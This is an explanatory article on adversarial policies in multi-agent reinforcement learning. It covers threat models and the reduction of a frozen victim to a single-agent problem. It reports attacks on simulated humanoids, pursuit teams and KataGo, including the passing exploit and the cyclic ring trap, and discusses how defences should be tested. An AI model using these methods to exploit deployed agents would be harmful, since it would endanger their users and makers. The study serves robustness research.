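# Defending deployed multi-agent reinforcement learning policies against adversarial policies

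## Adversarial policies and the games used to study them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An adversarial policy is a rule for choosing actions, trained by an attacker to make a particular deployed agent or team fail. The agent or team under attack is called the victim, and the one the attacker controls is called the adversary. The adversary makes only moves that the environment allows, yet the victim loses contests that it could win against a competent opponent. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on simulated wrestlers and footballers, on teams of pursuing agents, and on Go programs stronger than any human player.

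### Games between learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward. When the agent is alone, its environment responds to each action by fixed rules, so the best policy is well defined. When other agents act in the same environment, each agent's reward also depends on what the others do, so a policy that does very well against one opponent can do poorly against another.

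The usual model of a contest between two sides is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines in full. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the players take actions $a$ and $b$, and a reward $R(s,a,b)$ that one player gains and the other loses. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. In a wrestling match between two simulated robots, the state is the positions and velocities of both bodies, the actions are commands to the joints, and the reward can stay at zero until one robot falls.

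Write $\alpha$ for the adversary's policy and $\nu$ for the victim's. Over a game of $H$ steps the adversary expects to score

$$V(\alpha,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R(s_h,a_h,b_h)\right],$$

and the victim expects $-V(\alpha,\nu)$.

Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game of this kind, with one state, one step and a reward of 1, 0 or −1, and the remaining definitions are easiest to see there. A best response to $\nu$ is the policy that scores highest against it, $\mathrm{BR}(\nu) = \arg\max_{\alpha} V(\alpha,\nu)$. Against a player who always chooses rock, the best response is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\alpha^*,\nu^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

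$$V(\alpha,\nu^*) \le V(\alpha^*,\nu^*) \le V(\alpha^*,\nu) \quad \text{for all } \alpha, \nu.$$

Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Each player's expected score is then zero, and this score, $V^* = V(\alpha^*,\nu^*)$, is the value of the game.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard against the worst opponent it could meet:

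$$\mathrm{Expl}(\nu) = \max_{\alpha} V(\alpha,\nu) - V^*.$$

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 1/4. Yet the same player breaks even against a uniformly random opponent, and comes out ahead against one who always plays scissors. A tournament against those two would never reveal the weakness. (Some papers score a pair of policies rather than one. Murphy averages the two players' shortfalls, and other work adds them up; either total is zero exactly at an equilibrium.)

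Many of the agents that researchers have attacked learned by self-play, playing against current or earlier copies of themselves. Self-play is attractive because it supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage. But nobody knows during training which opponents the finished policy will have to face, which *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives as the reason for measuring exploitability. Self-play may also never converge. A rock-paper-scissors learner that always switches to whatever beats its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

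In small games, one can compute the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. This is infeasible in Go or simulated robotics, so researchers train an opponent by reinforcement learning instead. If that opponent follows policy $\hat\alpha$, then $V(\hat\alpha,\nu) - V^*$ is a lower bound on the true exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. An adversarial policy that wins therefore proves a weakness, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that none exists.

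### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) proposed the threat model, a description of what the attacker controls and knows, that later work builds on. The attacker controls the other player in the game. It can play against the victim as often as it likes and observe the victim's actions, but it cannot access the victim's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) or edit what the victim observes. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. Later papers call this way of training "victim-play".

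Papers differ in how much access they give the attacker. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, extended the model to two opposing teams and let the attacker see only part of the environment, though it knows the size of the victim's team. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their attacker somewhat more access. It could run the victim's network on any board position but could not read the weights, which is roughly the access that an owner of a commercial game program has. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended the idea to systems with more than two parties, where the attack comes through a neutral agent.

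Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning worked differently, by corrupting the victim's input. *CIVA* (2026) includes a clear formula for one of them, a method named PA-AD. At each step $t$ the attacker sees the victim's observation $o_t$ and adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to it. The attacker trains its choice of disturbance, with parameters $\phi$, to solve

$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

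where $r_t$ is the victim's reward and the constraint means that no single number in the observation may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In a zero-sum game an adversarial policy pursues the same objective, since the attacker's gain is the victim's loss. The two attacks part company over the constraint. The perturbing attacker may alter any input it likes, but only slightly. An adversarial policy may change what the victim sees by a large amount, but only in ways that its own actions can bring about under the transition rule $T$.

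For deployed systems, the second restriction is often more realistic. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can step into view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. Lan and others made KataGo, a leading Go program, play badly by adding two stones to the board. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to this attack, pointing out that an attacker with the power to force moves on its opponent could simply make it resign.

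A better Go player would also beat the victim through legal moves, so the threat model alone does not distinguish an attack from superior play. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. An adversary in such a cycle wins because of a weakness particular to its victim, not because it is good at the game.

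### Three settings

The first experiments used contests between simulated humanoid robots. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built the games and trained the players for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Each body has 23 degrees of freedom and 17 joints the agent can control. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The rules below are the ones Gleave and colleagues used when they attacked the released players.

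In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. In *Sumo*, two agents compete in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout in which the kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed within 3 units of the goal. A version of *Sumo* uses four-legged "ant" bodies, which have fewer joints to observe and control.

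Two of these rules differ from the originals in ways that matter for the results. Bansal and colleagues asked the blocker to stop the runner without falling down, so the runner's training partners had a reason to stay on their feet. In the original *Sumo*, the match was a draw if a player fell before any contact. Gleave and colleagues count such a fall as a loss, which lets an adversary win without touching its opponent.

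Team pursuit is the second setting. Ma and colleagues used two flat, two-dimensional games from a set that OpenAI released. In *Predator-prey*, the victim is a team of slower predators that cooperate to collide with faster prey, and the attacker controls the prey. *World Communication* adds food that rewards the prey for coming close, a forest that hides whoever is inside it, and a lead predator that sees everything and can signal to its teammates. Nobody wins or loses a pursuit game outright, so two measures take the place of a win rate:

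$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{episodes in which predators catch the prey}}{\text{all episodes}}, \qquad \text{collision frequency} = \frac{\text{total collisions}}{\text{all episodes}}.$$

The attacker tries to lower both the predators' catch rate and the number of collisions per episode. As a baseline, Ma and colleagues ran three trained predators against two scripted prey, which moved at constant speed in one direction and picked a new direction at random after a collision. Across their *Predator-prey* tests, the predators had a catch rate of 90 to 94 per cent, with about 13 collisions per episode. In *World Communication*, they had a catch rate of 84 per cent, with about 10 collisions per episode.

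The prey are faster than the predators, so a fall in the catch rate from that level may reflect competent running away as much as any flaw peculiar to the victim. When Ma and colleagues tested their adversarial prey against rule-following predators, the prey avoided capture no better than rule-following prey had. In one condition, the predators' catch rate was 31 per cent against the adversarial prey and 26 per cent against the rule-following prey. This suggests that part of what the adversarial prey had learned worked only against predators like those they had trained against.

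Go, the third setting, is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and both see the whole board. The victim is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network, trained by self-play, outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also runs a tree search that explores promising lines of play and evaluates the resulting positions. The number of positions it examines is called the number of visits, and more visits make it stronger. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. Their adversaries beat it in both settings. Because its strength depends so much on search, a win rate against KataGo is hard to interpret without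 the number of visits.

### The blocker that never stands up

A result in the game *You Shall Not Pass* made the problem widely known. The runner had learned by playing against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent; training in these games lasted between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

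The adversarial blocker learned to drop to the ground and lie there in a contorted position, never getting up, instead of trying to block the runner. The runner had an open path to the line but fell over without being touched. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal opponent, which stands up and tries to block.

The runner copes well with strange opponents in general but fails against behaviour that was trained against its particular policy. Gleave and colleagues tested it against two other opponents unlike anything in its training, one that took random actions and one that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1 per cent of games, so the unfamiliarity of a blocker lying on the floor cannot alone explain the runner's losses. When the runner could not see the adversary, it went back to winning, which suggests that the failure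 depends on what the runner observes rather than on any physical obstruction.

The other games gave less uniform results. In *Sumo*, an adversary that falls loses at once, so it could not win by lying down and instead learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best normal opponents did. In *Kick and Defend*, random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games, so a high win rate is weaker evidence that an adversary learned anything clever. The striking figure from *You Shall Not Pass* comes from a single trained runner, because the released collection contained only one for that game. The experiments show that an agent which beats competent opponents can have a severe weakness of this kind, but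 they are too few to show how common such weaknesses are.

### What a defence has to show

A defence changes the victim policy from $\nu$ to $\nu'$. Replaying the attack that beat $\nu$ is a necessary check, since a defence that does not stop the known adversary has achieved nothing. But this check measures only $V(\alpha_{\text{old}},\nu')$, the score of an adversary fitted to $\nu$. The best response to $\nu'$ may be quite different, so the old adversary's failure is little evidence of how $\nu'$ would perform against it.

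A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains again against the defended victim, either from scratch or from its earlier policy. If the new adversary wins as often as the old one did, the defence has replaced one weakness with another. Real attackers can also retrain whenever they can access the defended system, so this result matters most for a deployed policy.

The remaining check, which is easy to neglect, is to test the policy against normal opponents. A runner that ignored its opponent would be immune to an adversary that works by posture, but it would also run straight into a competent blocker. That kind of robustness may not be worth having. Good scores against normal opponents don't replace the adaptive attack, either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle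 agents, which exploit the quirks of that set but remain exploitable themselves.

Gleave and colleagues ran all three checks on their own first defence, but some later papers have not. A claim of robustness based only on tests against the old attackers deserves little weight. Even a complete set of results depends on the strength of the adaptive attacker. If that attacker is trained only briefly, or has less access than a real one would, an exploitable victim can look robust. Two defences are comparable only if the attackers used against them had the same access and amount of training.

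## What a fixed policy gives the attacker

Developers usually stop training an agent before they release it, so its policy stays fixed afterward. An attacker who can play against the released agent can keep learning. For the attacker, the two-player game becomes a single-agent decision problem, the kind that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms were designed for.

### Absorbing the victim into the environment

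In the two-player Markov game, the adversary chooses its own action $a$ but does not control the victim's action $b$. A victim with a fixed policy $\nu$, however, chooses $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(b \mid s)$, and this probability is the same in every game. One can therefore average over the victim's possible actions:

$$T_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad R_\nu(s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b).$$

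The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either equation. The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment with fixed rules. In Go, where the players alternate, one step of the MDP consists of the adversary's stone and KataGo's reply. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the runner becomes another moving object that obeys fixed rules, like a ball.

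The averaging loses nothing that matters to the adversary. Given the state, the two players choose their actions independently, so the expected reward for action $a$ is exactly $R_\nu(s,a)$. Adding up the steps gives

$$V(\alpha,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_\nu(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

so an optimal policy for the MDP is a best response to $\nu$ in the original game. In a small game one can find it by working backwards from the end. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the most that the adversary can expect to score from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

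$$Q_h(s,a) = R_\nu(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T_\nu(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{H+1} = 0,$$

and the best response picks an action with the highest $Q_h$ in each state. It never needs to randomise, because the victim's policy will not adjust to a predictable opponent.

An attacker can rarely do this calculation directly. Gleave and colleagues point out that $T_\nu$ contains the victim's policy, so it is unknown even to an attacker who knows the rules of the game. The attacker therefore has to learn from play. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses the same reduction and adds a second learner, which imitates the victim and passes what it learns to the adversary.

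Learning from play is much easier when the environment is stationary, meaning that its rules stay the same over time. When both sides are training, every change to $\nu$ changes $T_\nu$. The adversary's records of earlier games then describe an opponent that has since changed, and the best response keeps changing too. Against a fixed victim, every game is a sample from the same $T_\nu$. For repeated play of a small game, *AWESOME* proves that the learning algorithm of that name reaches a best response with probability 1 if the other players eventually settle on fixed strategies, including random ones.

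That proof does not extend to neural networks in large games, but experiments suggest that trained opponents often come close to the best possible result. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained networks to exploit fixed players in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, two games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The networks recovered between 86 and 97 per cent of the exact exploitability. In a simplified form of no-limit Texas hold'em, they recovered only 69 per cent, even against a very simple victim that always calls. Their method also used the victim's policy during its search, so an attacker without that access might do worse.

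More recently, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, built Solly, an agent for a bluffing game called Liar's Poker, and trained it by self-play. They then froze it and trained a small network against it with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the $Q$ values above. The method stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly, which works well here because old moves remain accurate evidence about a frozen opponent. In the two-player game, Solly won only 44 per cent of 1,000 hands against this exploiter and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Expert human players had roughly broken even with Solly, but over only 100 hands, too few to rule out an edge as large as the exploiter's.

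### An unbalanced rock-paper-scissors player

Suppose a victim plays rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Rock-paper-scissors has one state, so after the averaging step the adversary is left with three actions and a fixed expected reward for each:

$$R_\nu(\text{rock}) = 0.3 - 0.3 = 0, \qquad R_\nu(\text{paper}) = 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1, \qquad R_\nu(\text{scissors}) = 0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1.$$

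The best response is to play paper every time, and the victim then loses an average of 0.1 points a round, or 100 points over 1,000 rounds. If the victim instead chooses uniformly at random, every action gives the adversary an expected reward of zero, so the victim loses nothing on average even if its policy never changes.

Freezing therefore gives the attacker time to find a flaw that the policy already has. Exploitability depends on the current policy, whether or not it will change later. The results of single rounds vary so much that the adversary needs nearly 300 of them before its average gain from playing paper is two standard errors above zero. If the victim had meanwhile moved to playing paper with probability 0.4 and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each, always playing paper would earn nothing on average. The victim would be just as exploitable as before, this time by scissors,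 but the attacker would have to start looking again.

Most hand-written players of the game have such flaws. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. They trained two standard algorithms against each program separately, with four lengths of memory, and kept the best result. The trained opponents won by an average of 420 points a match. The most damaging opponent already among the 43 won by an average of 316, so training against a particular program exposed weaknesses that its rivals had not exploited. Lanctot and colleagues also measured a loss of about 9 points a match for a uniformly random player, which they attribute to taking the maximum of noisy estimates and to the predictability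 of computer-generated random numbers.

### Fixed parameters and fixed behaviour

A frozen policy can still vary its actions. It may choose them at random, like the rock-paper-scissors victim above, and the averaging step accounts for that randomness. It may also remember earlier moves and respond to them, so that it behaves differently against different opponents. Such a policy is still a fixed function that takes the history of the game as one of its inputs.

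To handle memory, let $m$ stand for whatever the victim remembers, and let $U$ be the rule that updates it. The adversary's problem becomes an MDP over pairs $(s,m)$:

$$T_\nu(s',m' \mid s,m,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s,m)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \mathbf{1}[\,m' = U(m,s,a,b)\,],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the victim's memory updates to $m'$ and 0 otherwise. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) contains a proof for repeated games in which the opponents remember a limited number of rounds. Some best response then depends only on this memory state, so an adversary gains nothing by remembering more than its victims do.

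CopyBot, one of the programs in Lanctot and colleagues' collection, plays whatever beats its opponent's previous move. If the adversary has just played rock, CopyBot plays paper, so the adversary should play scissors. CopyBot then plays rock, which loses to paper, and then scissors, which loses to rock. An adversary that cycles through rock, scissors and paper therefore wins every round after the first. CopyBot's moves are evenly divided among the three options, like those of the unexploitable uniform player, but the adversary can predict each one from its own previous move. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) notes that opponents that look only at the learner's recent moves give the learner, here the adversary, an especially simple problem, because its own moves determine the next state exactly and it only has to discover the rewards.

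Memory can still make a policy harder to attack. An opponent that takes the last ten rounds into account can distinguish $9^{10}$ histories, or about 3.5 billion, which is too many for an attacker to visit. Neural networks reduce this difficulty somewhat by treating similar histories alike. All of the *Sumo* and *Kick and Defend* victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked were recurrent networks, which carry an internal summary of the game from one step to the next. The *Sumo* victim kept toppling over in front of a kneeling adversary despite having this memory.

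The same argument covers a victim that draws one policy at random from a fixed pool before each game, since the draw is also a fixed rule. It could even cover an agent that keeps learning after deployment, since the training algorithm is a fixed rule and one could count the agent's changing parameters as part of $m$. But the argument is not useful there, because this memory may hold millions of numbers that the attacker cannot see, and it does not reset between games. The attacker could no longer play the same victim twice, which was the main benefit of facing a frozen one.

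### Teams with partial views

The attack on pursuing teams needs a slightly longer derivation because each side has several agents and the adversary's agents see only part of the state. Ma and colleagues model the contest as a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game. At step $t$, the adversary's team receives observations $o_t$ and chooses a joint action $a_t$, while the victim's team sees the full state $s_t$ and chooses $b_t$. They state in Proposition 1 that if the victim's joint policy is fixed, the environment's transitions depend only on the adversary's joint policy.

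The proof starts with the probability of a whole game $\tau$, meaning a complete sequence of states, observations and actions. With $O$ for the rule that produces the observations, it is

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,b_t)\, O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1},a_t,b_t)\, \nu(b_t \mid s_t)\, \alpha(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Every factor except $\alpha$ stays the same while the attacker trains. Collecting those factors into a single term $C_\nu(\tau)$ gives

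$$P(\tau) = C_\nu(\tau)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\alpha(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad V(\alpha,\nu) = \sum_\tau C_\nu(\tau)\left[\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\alpha(a_t \mid o_t)\right] G(\tau),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the adversary's total reward in that game. The proposition's wording is a little loose, since the laws of motion still affect what happens. What the proof establishes is that $\alpha$ is the only thing left that can change either the games or the score.

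The reduced problem is slightly harder than in the two-player case. If the attacker controls a single prey, there is still only one learner, but it has to act on incomplete information. If the attacker controls several, each prey's environment is not fully stationary, because its teammates change their behaviour during training. However, the prey share a goal, and standard multi-agent algorithms handle this. Ma and colleagues' attacks worked both with DDPG, which trains each agent separately, and with MADDPG, which pools the team's information during training.

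Neither derivation requires the game to be zero-sum. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the reduction to two self-driving cars with fixed policies and an adversarial agent sharing the road. But the reassuring part of the rock-paper-scissors example does depend on the zero-sum assumption. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving.

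### How much cheaper the attack is

In both the humanoid and the pursuit games, training an adversary took a small fraction of the effort that had gone into the victim.

| Contest | Training the victim | Training the adversary | Adversary as share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid games (Gleave and colleagues) | 680–1,360 million timesteps | 20 million timesteps | 1.5–2.9% |
| Pursuit, DDPG (Ma and colleagues) | 18 hours | 25 minutes | 2.3% |
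| Pursuit, MADDPG (Ma and colleagues) | 32 hours | 46 minutes | 2.4% |
| Pursuit, steps until performance levels off (Ma and colleagues) | about 700,000 | about 20,000 | 2.9% |

The humanoid attack took about eight hours on four processor cores, which a hobbyist could easily manage. The pursuit times are averages over five combinations of team sizes and include the extra work Ma and colleagues' method does to handle a limited view. Plain training against the frozen victim took roughly half as long but usually produced a weaker attack.

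These ratios somewhat understate the training an attack requires. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim from different random starting points and reported the best, so the total was nearer 100 million timesteps, or 7 to 15 per cent of the victim's training. They had also tested 100 training configurations, though an attacker needs to do this only once and can reuse the settings. In the pursuit games, the victims' training time covers 2.5 million steps, continuing long after their performance had levelled off. The last row of the table avoids this problem, and the ratio there is still under 3 per cent.

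The gap is unsurprising because the victim has to learn to play any opponent it might meet, while the attacker needs only one way of playing that works against one policy. Solly learned from billions of hands of Liar's Poker, and its exploiter learned from a million steps. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger network for the exploiter, but it did no better.

Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training an opponent needs to beat a policy as a separate measure of the policy's strength. A chess program that always resigns and one that loses only to a single very clever line of play can have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. But the second program is better, and an opponent needs more training to beat it. The humanoid and pursuit victims did poorly by this measure. Both were small networks in simulated games, though, so their ratios may be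 a poor guide to how much training an attack on a larger system would take.

### Why developers freeze policies, and what follows for every copy

Developers have good reasons to accept this exposure. According to Gleave and colleagues, the standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults after validation. An agent that keeps learning also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and Ma and colleagues warn that on real hardware this can damage a robot or crash a drone. Manufacturers may offer upgrades, but the policy stays fixed between them, possibly for months or years.

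Freezing the policy also helps the defender test it. A developer can use the same reduction to train adversaries against the final policy before release, and the results will still apply afterwards. If the agent kept learning, the results would become outdated as its policy changed, and its opponents would gain some influence over what it learned.

The drawback grows with the number of copies sold. Every copy contains the same $\nu$, so in the same surroundings an adversary faces the same $T_\nu$ and has the same best response to every copy. An attacker could buy one unit, train an adversary against it in private and then use that adversary on other units without further training. Ma and colleagues conclude that a single adversarial policy puts all of a manufacturer's customers at risk, and they count the manufacturer as a potential victim too. The attack carries over better when the surroundings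 are more alike, because $T_\nu$ also contains the physical rules $T$. An adversary that learned to topple a robot on a smooth floor may need more training to do so on grass.

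## Why stronger play does not remove the weakness

An agent can play very well and still lose to an adversarial policy. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet an adversary that loses to beginners beats it almost every time. The humanoid and pursuit victims left open whether stronger agents would fail this way, because they were small networks of modest skill and a stronger player makes fewer mistakes for an adversary to exploit.

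### Average and worst-case scores

Developers usually judge an agent by its results against the opponents they have to hand, such as rival programs and earlier versions of the agent. Write $D$ for that mix of opponents. The victim's score against an opponent $\alpha$ is $-V(\alpha,\nu)$, so its average score $A$ and its worst score $W$ are

$$A(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim D}\left[-V(\alpha,\nu)\right], \qquad W(\nu) = \min_{\alpha}\left[-V(\alpha,\nu)\right] = -V^* - \mathrm{Expl}(\nu).$$

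The worst score can never exceed the average, but otherwise the two can move independently. Suppose a program has a flaw that makes it lose one game in 10,000 against its usual opponents. Removing the flaw would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which no ordinary tournament would detect. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it in every game. The program's average score can therefore improve for years while its worst score stays the same.

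Perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every Go program is exploitable to some degree. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical standard called human robustness. It involves a hypothetical all-knowing observer who may pause the agent at any point and hand a few decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The agent is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. An agent that loses only to brilliant play can pass this test, but one that makes blunders a club player would avoid fails it, however well it plays the rest of the time.

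### What self-play misses

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but real training stops after a finite number of games. Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial policies exist fundamentally because self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium in finite time, and any policy short of one is exploitable. In a two-player zero-sum game, the second claim follows from the definitions. But a policy is exploitable even if a perfect opponent would beat it only slightly more often than it would beat an equilibrium policy, so finite training alone does not explain a victim that loses nearly every game.

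The size of the weakness depends on what happens in the training games, where the agent plays a copy that shares its misjudgements as well as its skill. If neither copy recognises that a kind of position is dangerous, neither will steer towards it on purpose, and the agent will rarely lose because of the error. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove the easy exploits. The ones that remain are those that two similar players seldom stumble on.

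Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play training can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither copy of the agent gains from a small change in how it plays, although a very different opponent would win easily. Training only against an equally strong opponent that reasons identically may also discourage the agent from exploring. They consider this the most likely remaining explanation for the failures in Go, but no experiment has yet isolated it.

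Self-play also works best when a player that can beat an opponent can also beat everyone that opponent can beat. This property is called transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors lacks it because its moves beat each other in a cycle. Rating systems that give each player a single number rely on transitivity. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. If so, cycles might affect beginners but should hardly affect a program as strong as KataGo.

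### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues developed their attack in 2022 and 2023 by adapting KataGo's own training method. During self-play, KataGo's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. That model would be wrong for an adversary, whose opponent plays quite differently. The adversary's search therefore sampled a move from the victim's own network whenever it was the victim's turn. This exactly models a KataGo that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. A more accurate version ran a complete search for the victim at each of its turns, which multiplied the computation by the victim's number of search visits.

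The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's, and started from random weights. Against full-strength KataGo it would have lost every game at first and learned slowly, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary began against an early, weak one. It moved on to a stronger network each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the final network, the researchers gradually increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

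The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules KataGo trained on, the game ends when both players pass in a row, and a program then scores the board as it stands. KataGo passed while a few enemy stones were still in its territory, and these cancelled the points it expected there. In a sample of 250 games, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, yet it lost 247 of them. Training this adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo. But the attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and it failed entirely at 32 visits.

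Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might change the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 46 per cent of their games, and it beat the first adversary in all 1,000 games they played. A second adversary, trained from scratch against the patched program, learned to exploit a different weakness.

The second attack took much more computation, though still far less than training its expert victim, KataGo. It used 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor), or 14 per cent of the estimated computation for KataGo's training, compared with under 3 per cent in most of the humanoid and pursuit games. Most of this went on running the victim's searches, since the adversary played less than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had in training. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation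 already won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the full attack's share to about 10 per cent.

### The cyclic trap

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from the outside, and KataGo often doesn't respond to these moves. When the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring.

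A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed one such game. KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, put its chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, using moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find, so it clearly fails the test of human robustness. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside the ring first. Usually KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapses only when the ring is nearly lost, often one move before the capture.

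The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change had almost no effect on the score, the best moves or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare.

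The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at the superhuman setting of 4,096 visits. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it wins or loses by a large margin. In sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

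The adversary plays poorly against people. A Go novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat it by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white. The team also let the public play it for a month on an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In these games it was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it much, because it also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Transitivity fails here at a level of skill where Czarnecki and colleagues' argument suggests it should hold.

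KataGo's long training gave it some protection. A network from about a quarter of the way through, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. The final network did much better against such simple scripts, and the most successful one won only 45 per cent of games even when KataGo had the less favourable colour. But extra strength did not help in the same way against trained opponents. The finished cyclic adversary did well against both networks and poorly against a far weaker one from early in training. Wang and colleagues think the weak network survived because it made many defensive moves that were not strictly necessary, some of which happened to save the ring.

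### How far more search helps

Search is KataGo's way of checking its own judgement, so more of it ought to expose the trap. It does, but slowly.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
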